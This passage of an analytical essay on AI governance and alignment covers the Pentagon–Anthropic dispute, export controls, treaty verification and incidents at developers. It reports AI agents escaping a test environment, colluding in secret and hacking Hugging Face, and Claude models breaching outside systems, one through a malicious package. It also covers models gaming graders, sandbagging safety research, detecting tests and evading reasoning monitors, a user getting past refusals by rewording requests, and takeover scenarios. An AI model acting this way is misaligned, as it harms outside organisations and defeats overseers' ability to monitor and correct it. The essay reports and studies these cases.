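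That night Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would supply the department instead. He said the agreement reflected OpenAI's own bans on domestic mass surveillance and on the use of force without human responsibility, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). In a memo to his staff that leaked within days, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Without the full contract, outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI won the terms Anthropic had wanted or accepted weaker ones. Hegseth had instructed his department in January to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other technology firms to run AI on its classified networks, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

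Hegseth had invoked two different laws, so two courts heard the case, and they disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also quoted an email that Emil Michael, who wrote the justification for the designation, sent to Amodei a day after it became formal, saying that the two sides were "very close here". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority thought it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case,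 and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in mid-November.

Anthropic kept its limits, and says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. The government avoided the limits by switching suppliers. This shows how a state can overrule a developer, and how little one developer's principles achieve when others can do the same job.

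It is a poor example of a state ignoring alignment, though. Michael's justification warned that a model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and the appeals court worried about models that stop working without warning. Officers with these concerns want a model that follows orders and proof that nobody has given it other loyalties. They object to limits on how they may use an obedient model, but they would welcome research that makes it more obedient.

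Some requests to lift a limit are legitimate. People who fight epidemics need answers that a company should not give to strangers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

### Washington as gatekeeper

Trump revoked the Biden administration's rules on reviewing powerful AI models in January 2025. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes as similar in structure to the old requirement, but voluntary for companies. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials develop secret tests of models' hacking abilities and decide what level makes a model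 a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the government helps choose. The order states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing.

Trump had postponed an earlier signing because he feared that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of goods and technology abroad, to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The law firm advised other AI companies to consider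 whether they could determine their users' nationality.

Two weeks later the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and the models returned the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards. But according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was unclear which changes or assurances had satisfied the officials. Without knowing that, outsiders can't judge how much safer the models became.

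OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, without an order, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Lawfare concluded that the voluntary framework and the export controls together amount to a licensing system. A developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products overnight will probably treat a request as an order. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so companies and the public could not check which standards it applied.

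These episodes support the claim that only a few developers matter, at least for the best closed models. A single Commerce Department directive to one company, Anthropic, cut off every customer from two of the world's most capable models. This worked because Anthropic controlled the computers the models ran on and is an American company with a lot to lose. If as many people could train such models as can write a computer virus, no department could keep up with them.

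They also show that a government with this power will use it for its own idea of safety. Within four months, the same administration punished Anthropic for limiting what the military could do with its models, and withdrew the company's models because it thought them too dangerous in the hands of others. A government can consistently want a tool to be unrestricted for itself and restricted for everyone else. People who hope that governments will insist on careful AI development should expect them to exempt their own armies and spies.

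### Models that no order can recall

While Anthropic's two models were offline, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 was winning praise in Silicon Valley. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that the Chinese model arrived while Washington was still debating how to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. GLM-5.2 was less capable than either, but a company in Cairo or Paris that had lost access to Claude could download it and keep it permanently.

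The US government could order American hosting services to drop a Chinese model and forbid federal agencies to use it, but it can't delete copies on computers in other countries. Restricting American models also hurts defenders. One security researcher told Axios that he uses frontier models to find out what attackers will soon be able to do, and worried that people like him would be less able to anticipate this if they lost access. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought Chinese military hackers were probably "laughing hilariously" at Americans cutting each other off.

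Governments can study open-weight models for as long as they like without asking the developer, as the British and American testing institutes did with Kimi K3. This gives defenders some warning, though it cannot stop anyone from using the model.

China's government is the one best placed to stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing a dangerous model. It regulated generative AI earlier than most countries. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to respect "core socialist values". Providers whose services could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A technical standard from February 2024 requires developers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. Developers also need 500 questions that the model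 should answer, and it may refuse at most 5 per cent of those.

These rules show that a state can make all its developers, large and small, test their models and train them to refuse some requests. The rules are much less useful against catastrophe. Most of the risks in the standard concern what a model says, such as subversive or discriminatory remarks. The *Interim Measures* also apply only to services for the public in mainland China, and exempt research and products kept out of that market. China therefore controls a model's behaviour in a Chinese chatbot much more strictly than what a foreigner does with the downloaded parameters. Chinese standards officials discussed loss of control in a framework from September 2025, but it is not binding.

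### Laws that American politicians and companies want

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announced Anthropic's pause in releases, also outlined a law for frontier developers. The law would require them to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block a risky training run. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under this law a developer that had built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

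The waiting period is the most unusual part because it covers what a company does with a model in private, while most existing precautions apply only when a company releases one. A developer that stopped all work for 90 days would lose all of a three-month lead over open-weight models, or a bit less than half of a seven-month lead, and would face the same delay with each big advance. The actual loss would be smaller because staff could keep working with older models. Still, a foreign competitor that did not wait would gain ground, and an American law cannot make it wait.

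David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, Axios reported in December. The charge is partly plausible. Anthropic already employs people who write risk assessments and run tests, while a smaller competitor would have to hire them, and a regulator could come to depend on experts from the companies it regulates. But a firm that only wanted to keep competitors out would be unlikely to propose letting officials stop its own training runs. A better objection is that the plan would give the power to block training to the same officials who blacklisted Anthropic over a contract. Lawmakers could limit that danger by publishing the criteria for blocking training and allowing quick appeals to a court.

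The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the magazine Reason objects that the list of traits is broad enough to cover systems people already use. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) is a priority for the next Congress. Congress has not passed the bill and seems unlikely to do so soon, given the Trump administration's worries about China.

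California and New York have passed their own laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury, but a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### Rules that need a test

Enforcing any of these laws would require measurement. Officials would need to tell which systems have "precursor" traits to enforce a ban on them, and they would need a scale of strength to enforce a waiting period for a "much stronger" model. Casar's narrower ban poses an even harder problem because AI already writes most of the code at leading developers. A law would need to say how much of the work an AI system may do before it counts as building its own successor, and inspectors would need a way to measure that.

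Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) call this kind of work technical AI governance. Their *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* groups unsolved problems by what a regulator must be able to do, such as assess a model, get access to it, verify what its developer says, and keep it secure. The problems range from basic ones, such as making test results reliable, to specific ones, such as proving where a chip is.

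Testing for dangerous abilities has advanced the most since then, as the British and American institutes' measurements of hacking skill show. The June executive order relies on such tests to decide which models it covers, and a scale like CAISI's could give "much stronger" a legal meaning. But the tests can only show that a model has an ability, not that it lacks one, because when a model fails to complete an attack, the testers may have used it badly or it may have held back.

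Tests of alignment are much less advanced. To certify that a model will not resist correction, an evaluator would need to know how it behaves when it has a real chance to resist, and nobody can safely give it that chance. A simulation is an imperfect substitute because a capable model may notice that it is being tested. Reading the model's intentions from its parameters would avoid this problem, but researchers cannot yet do so reliably. The Pentagon had much the same difficulty when it called Claude a black box. Until researchers can do better, a law requiring aligned models will in practice require only documents that the regulator accepts as evidence of alignment.

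So someone who thinks governance matters more than alignment still has reason to want some alignment research to succeed. Unlike work on making a chatbot more pleasant, methods for detecting a model's hidden goals directly help regulators.

### Checking a treaty

A treaty between the United States and China would also need verification, because neither would take the other's word. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for each side to check the other's training runs. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the parameters they were working on, short enough to reveal nothing about the model. Developers would keep a log of each training run. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, match their fingerprints to the logs, and repeat small parts of the training to check that the logs were accurate.

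Inspectors would not need to sample many chips. Suppose that China's million or so H100 equivalents were all H100s and that 1 per cent of them, or 10,000 chips, were used in a forbidden training run. That is enough to repeat the final training of DeepSeek's R1 in about 19 days. If inspectors examined 300 chips at random, they would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of picking at least one chip used in the run.

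The logs are a bigger problem. Repeating a calculation on a chip does not always give exactly the same result, because tiny rounding differences add up. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small mismatches, which a cheat could exploit. In 2021, researchers proposed proof-of-learning, a method of proving that a training run took place. Within about two years, several of them had helped to show that a forged record could pass its checks.

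Inspectors also have to know where the chips are. A chip can prove that it is near a trusted computer by answering a signal quickly. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a signal goes there and back within four milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 600 kilometres away. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that uses this method. Because customers would choose whether to install it, the software is of little use against dishonest companies, though it can help an honest one prove that its chips have not been stolen or smuggled.

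The parts of a verification system are at different stages of readiness, and the system as a whole remains unproven. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 were still asking the US government to help develop verification tools. Building these tools takes engineers and years of testing, so governments that wait until they want a treaty may be unable to verify compliance with it.

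Even a good monitoring system would miss training runs below a certain size. Satellites can spot a data centre that draws a gigawatt, since it needs huge buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. A training run as large as R1's needs about 6,250 chips for a month. Including cooling, they would draw roughly 9 megawatts, less than a hundredth as much, and could sit in an ordinary-looking warehouse. As training methods improve, a run of that size will produce more capable models. A treaty could therefore restrain the few developers at the frontier for as long as they need enormous data centres, but a government content to stay a year or two behind would be much harder to detect.

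## Failures at developers that want safe systems

Laws, treaties and inspections can make developers try to build safe systems, but trying helps only if they know how. Human choices are not the whole problem, because a developer can want control of its models and still lack it. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want that control. Some people who resigned from them in 2026 thought neither was careful enough, but both companies test their models, monitor many of them and publish a good deal about what goes wrong. In the summer of 2026, both discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, although nobody had asked them to.

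In each of these failures, training produced behaviour that nobody wanted, and people didn't use existing methods that could have prevented part of the problem. Better management can get those methods used, but the rest of the problem is technical and needs research.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts open-weight models. The models were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because the specified flaw couldn't be used to break in.

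OpenAI allowed two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research to spend six days on its premises examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to write to one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

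Their goal was trivial compared with what they did. Most had already obtained the hidden text by a shortcut, but they believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They hoped to find information about this grader on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the text they already had.

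METR found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and found none that had concluded it was allowed. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined it. A few refused. When one agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, although the group was breaking into real companies' systems at the time. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

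This is hard to explain as a misunderstanding, though the details should be treated with caution. The investigators had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long or nearly so, and left most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. METR says it cannot rule out that those copies misled it. The check on whether agents knew they were doing something unintended covered only 10 to 30 records, but OpenAI's own investigators also found agents expressing the same doubts and continuing anyway.

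### What OpenAI's staff missed and what training taught

People were responsible for a large share of the failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant these findings were. They repaired the affected system, which happened to erase the agents' messages. They then allowed the tests to restart, and the agents soon had a new message board.

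Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Some of them then turned to OpenAI's own network and eventually gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

OpenAI ran this test without two precautions that required no new ideas. The first was monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning and look for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI already used them on many training runs but had not switched them on for this test. It estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The second was the set of instructions and software that surrounds its models in ChatGPT. In a later test, adding these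 made models less likely to compromise the infrastructure around them, by up to a factor of a hundred or more.

The training records show that part of the failure was technical. During a training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and for the code that would grade them, and training then rewarded some of this. Forbidden communication between agents also became more common. OpenAI thinks it began with exercises that taught models to cooperate on a shared task, then spread to tasks they should have done alone. The agents were also very poor at giving up on tasks they could not solve. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

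OpenAI wanted persistence and teamwork, which make a better product, but both appeared in situations where they did harm. METR didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so this part of the explanation comes only from OpenAI.

The attack needed both a test environment with holes and agents that went beyond their task, so it would be a mistake to assign each a percentage of the blame. Fixing either one would have stopped the attack. The two are also linked, because a persistent agent looks for holes. These agents got out through previously unknown flaws in other companies' software.

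### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents where Claude models had got into the systems of outside organisations. The models were doing exercises built by the security firm Irregular. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. On 30 July Anthropic judged this to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

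In September, after a closer look at the first three incidents, Anthropic changed its mind and concluded that the models' false belief that they were offline did not excuse what they did. It had also overlooked some records, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

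In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside computers had already installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model wrote throughout that everything around it was a simulation.

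Anthropic tested whether the model had good grounds for that belief. Researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and those copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated about 1 per cent of it that way. The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of these replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it still acted outside the test environment in roughly 45 per cent of them, as before.

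Only a direct statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan. Reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch worked in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder came right before its next action, but in only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier.

The other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that it was attacking a real company with the same name as the fictional target, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped on its own when it recognised a real company, which Anthropic counted in July as a hopeful sign. When Anthropic later replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

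Again, people could have prevented all of this. Nobody at either company checked every route to the internet beforehand or watched the runs live, and the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. The models also had no way to quit, though a sentence or two in the instructions could have let them abandon a broken task. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task eight times. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with permission to abandon a broken task, the model did so every time within four steps of losing its target.

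In a fifth case, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. A failure to block access doesn't explain this case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

### The version that people preferred

One decision about Mythos 5 is particularly hard to classify as a technical or a human failure. Anthropic had training exercises in which a task was impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted this and did not try to get around the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly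 worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Anthropic released the version without the exercises as Mythos 5 and now calls leaving them out a mistake.

The company needed a better test as well as a stricter rule. Someone who puts governance first could fairly say that it chose the more convenient product, but its staff also had a test that could not distinguish a harmless fluctuation from a serious fault. A rule that the company must choose the better-aligned version would have picked the right one here, but the evidence would have looked much the same if the difference had been noise.

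Later experiments suggest that the exercises do help. Anthropic scored models from 1 to 10 on how badly they twisted evidence to justify going on, with 1 the best. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version trained with more of the exercises averaged 2.8. Newer models, which had more of this training and fewer exercises that rewarded cheating, also did better in two kinds of simulated test:

| Model | Did something severely harmful in a hacking exercise | Tried to leave the test environment during other work |
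|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The hacking figures probably exaggerate the danger, because the program running the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The two newest models did severe harm only after correctly stating that the setting was fake. Even so, a third of runs is a lot for a fault that the company already knew about and was trying to remove. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, or explain why it was so severe in Mythos 5.

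The evidence about cheating is better. Researchers trained a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat for rewards and put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. It attacked the simulated company in 38 per cent of runs. None of the eight ordinary Claude models they tested ever did.

### Models that side with the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores what a model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell the two apart.

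They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies further on invented documents. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other set said the reverse. Then each copy got a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

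| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late stage, what the model believed about the grader mattered almost five times as much. The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 programming tests, though more on some than on others. Customers used different versions of o3, and safety training might have changed the result. Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard methods are enough, because a model that correctly guesses what its grader wants gets full marks, so training doesn't correct it.

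This failure is almost entirely technical. Nobody at OpenAI chose to teach the model to break promises, and no security team missed a warning. People did decide to rely heavily on reinforcement learning with imperfect graders, but nobody has perfect ones.

A model that aims to please graders also makes the alignment tests that careful institutions depend on less reliable. These tests are graded too, so the model will tend to do well on them whatever it would do when nobody is checking.

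### A model that recognises tests

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Some evidence supported the claim about alignment. OpenAI had built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would attack beyond its authorised target. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. But Astra often detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which had early access to the model, concluded that this made Apollo's own tests much less useful, according to the news site Transformer.

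In November OpenAI described a failure that those tests had missed. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that staff had seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they used it for some kinds of safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched programming tasks. Astra completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the work was framed as research on making AI more capable, but only about 10 per cent when it was framed as safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

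Højmark and colleagues faced the same difficulty in their study of o3. They used invented documents partly because a capable model may suspect that a preference stated openly in its instructions is a test. In one example they selected, GPT-5.5 was told that its grader and its users wanted different things. It treated this as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer.

### Whether careful institutions would have been enough

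The July incidents are some of the best evidence for the governance-first view. Proper isolation, live monitoring and a duty to escalate warnings would very probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and a regulator could have required all of them a year earlier. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause whatever triggered it. Großmann argues that technical alignment should complement political and institutional measures rather than replace them, and OpenAI's timeline strongly supports that view.

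An institution cannot require a method nobody has. A regulator can order a company to monitor every test, but it can't usefully order the company to train a model that ignores its grader's preferences, or to remove the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which Anthropic looked for and could not find. It could forbid the company to continue until these problems are solved, which may well be the right decision, but someone would still have to do the research to solve them.

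The institutional remedies also depend on technical ones. The monitors that would have caught the Hugging Face attack work by reading a model's reasoning, so they are useful only while models write out the reasoning that matters. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade these monitors when testers told them to try, although Astra generally broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend, because the company has "no good substitute" for this kind of monitoring. A law that requires such monitoring won't protect anyone if the monitoring stops working.

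Isolation suits tests, but companies buy agents to work with their email, code and customer records, and an agent cut off from all of these is of little use. Agents also fail during real work. In May 2026, before any of these disclosures, METR published a report on agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of the agents had tried to hide what they had done.

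### Whether training itself is the danger

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks the danger comes from how developers train their models. In November 2026 he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. If he is right, today's training methods endanger even a conscientious developer, and the danger will grow as models become more capable.

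The experiment with o3 and OpenAI's finding that training rewarded some of the cheating both support the mechanism he describes. Ethical doubts rarely stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but those agents were mainly trying to pass a test. His forecast of a takeover within three years requires models that are far more capable and that either pursue larger goals or are even less restrained in how they pursue them.

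Stephen Casper comes closest to the opposite view. He told Steven Byrnes that people are probably already good enough at alignment to be safe. None of the incidents came anywhere near a catastrophe, and ordinary precautions would have stopped most of them, so they don't refute him. But they give some support to Byrnes's reply that alignment is still unsolved. Anthropic audited Mythos 5 for alignment before releasing it and found no sign of a fault this severe.

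Anthropic takes a position between the two. It believes current training methods can probably correct the particular faults it found, and the newer models' results partly support this. But it also says nobody yet knows how to make extremely powerful models reliably aligned. Casper's view would be much better supported if models kept improving on tests they could not recognise as tests, but Anthropic expects such tests to become harder to build as models become more capable.

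## What leading developers can do with a head start

Even if the leading developers learn to control very powerful systems, others will be able to build or download comparable ones within months, and some will skip the safety methods. The small number of developers who reach the frontier first is therefore reassuring only if they can use their lead to protect people in ways that outlast it.

In *The second system problem*, the blogger Dynomight explains the difficulty with a short story. A careful person solves the very hard problem of building an AI that would never hurt anyone. Someone sloppier admires the result, builds another AI without getting the safety right, and everyone dies. Laws, secrecy, limits on hardware or worldwide surveillance might prevent the second system, but Dynomight considers these separate from alignment research and perhaps harder.

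Leading developers could also try to limit the damage that any one system could do. In Bostrom's imagined world of home-made nuclear bombs, people might survive by spreading out. The most powerful American warhead causes heavy damage within a radius of about 3 kilometres, an area that would hold some 1,200 people at the average density of the continental United States. Manhattan is about 670 times as dense, so people would have to give up cities. Dynomight expects such measures to work even less well against an adversary much cleverer than the people it attacks.

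Alignment research would help directly if it produced a guardian, a safe AI that protects people from unsafe ones. But many ways of making an AI safe would also make it a poor guardian. An AI with limited abilities will lose to one without limits, and an AI that can only answer questions can't intervene at all. Dynomight concludes that a guardian will work only if it stops everyone else from building AI, if its head start is so large that nobody ever catches up, or if making it safe doesn't make it less effective.

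That last condition is stricter than necessary because it compares two systems with equal resources. The leading developers have far more computing power than most of their rivals, so a guardian that gives up a tenth of its performance may still beat a rival with a hundredth of its chips. This works if defending takes roughly as much effort as attacking. If the defender has to stop every attack, even a large advantage in chips may not be enough.

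### If every system obeys its owner

Dynomight's careless builder makes a system that nobody controls. Seth Herd, who works on alignment, fears a disaster even if every system does what its owner says. His argument in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* has five steps:

1. Developers who solve alignment will probably build AGI that follows orders. This looks easier than giving it good values, and people who run such projects like power.
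2. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first owners of AGI will probably not carry out a "pivotal act", an action that prevents anyone else from building one. It would be risky or bloody, and they may lack the nerve.
3. AGI therefore spreads to more and more owners, and soon it can improve itself.
4. Sooner or later one owner tells an AGI to hide, build its own factories, make itself more intelligent and develop new weapons.
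5. Whoever attacks first probably wins. The result could be extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do. His version has only one round and a growing number of players.

One commenter argued that it is contradictory to claim both that the first attack wins and that a pivotal act is too hard. A successful first attack is itself a pivotal act, and if pivotal acts are too hard, an attacker cannot stop new rivals from appearing either. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, so decent people will put it off and the person who finally acts is likely to be one of the worst.

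After the discussion he revised the second step. He now expects the first groups with AGI to attempt a pivotal act before the technology spreads, even at considerable risk. He also thinks the world could survive for a while, but not indefinitely, with a handful of superintelligent systems under a few governments, much as it has survived with nine nuclear powers. He hopes that the first people to talk to a superhuman AGI will see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits so that other governments agree to it, and enforce it with as little violence as possible.

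The argument depends on attackers having a large advantage, which Herd mostly asserts rather than demonstrates. An AI owner who wants to build a secret robot industry has to hide it from rivals who have similar AI and are looking for it. But nobody has shown that defenders would win either, and Herd is right that alignment in the narrow sense doesn't settle the matter.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, is more hopeful. He compares AI development to a race through a minefield in which one explosion endangers all the runners. Careful developers must go slowly enough to avoid the mines but fast enough to stay ahead of careless ones. They need enough combined power to "contain" the careless developers they can't persuade, either by preventing them from deploying dangerous systems or by preventing those systems from causing a catastrophe.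 Karnofsky's suggestions for doing this vary greatly in how much alignment they require.

### Repairing software before attackers have equal tools

A developer whose model is unusually good at finding security flaws can let defenders use it first. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the lag before a dangerous ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". During that time people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

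Toner argues against trying to keep such abilities from spreading for ever. Nuclear controls work partly because a bomb needs a lot of uranium. If technical progress kept reducing the amount, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of it. Controls on AI would have to become more invasive in the same way, while becoming less effective. Even the real nuclear controls required a treaty, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

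In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a Lawfare article, Tom Uren (2026) calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The man carelessly edited his CV on a computer he was using for attacks. He told the models that his work was authorised. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. Uren concludes that governments should spend less effort on safeguards and export bans and more on preparing for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos on their desk.

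He is probably right about the long run. About two months after his article, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in tests of hacking ability. But a restriction that is bound to fail can still be worth having if defenders use the time well. Toner supports modest delays for this reason, and Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the best test so far of what defenders can do with a delay.

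Anthropic had already worked with Mozilla to find flaws in Firefox, as Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found its first serious flaw in about 20 minutes. Over two weeks the model searched nearly 6,000 code files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. The reports included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as Mozilla had fixed in all of 2025. Finding a flaw cost roughly a tenth as much as turning one into an attack, which gave defenders an advantage, but Ben Asher and colleagues did not expect it to last.

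Mozilla then built its own system, in which a model has to write and run a test that triggers any flaw it reports. This removed most of the false alarms that had made earlier AI reports a nuisance. With Mythos Preview, the system found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, 180 of them high-severity. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

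In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla argues that AI could end attackers' long-standing advantage over defenders. An attacker needs only one flaw and can spend months of expert work looking for it, while a defender has to find them all. If a machine can cheaply find every flaw that a person could, the defender can search all of the code. "The defects are finite", Mozilla writes, though it adds that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, and the flaws in it could multiply.

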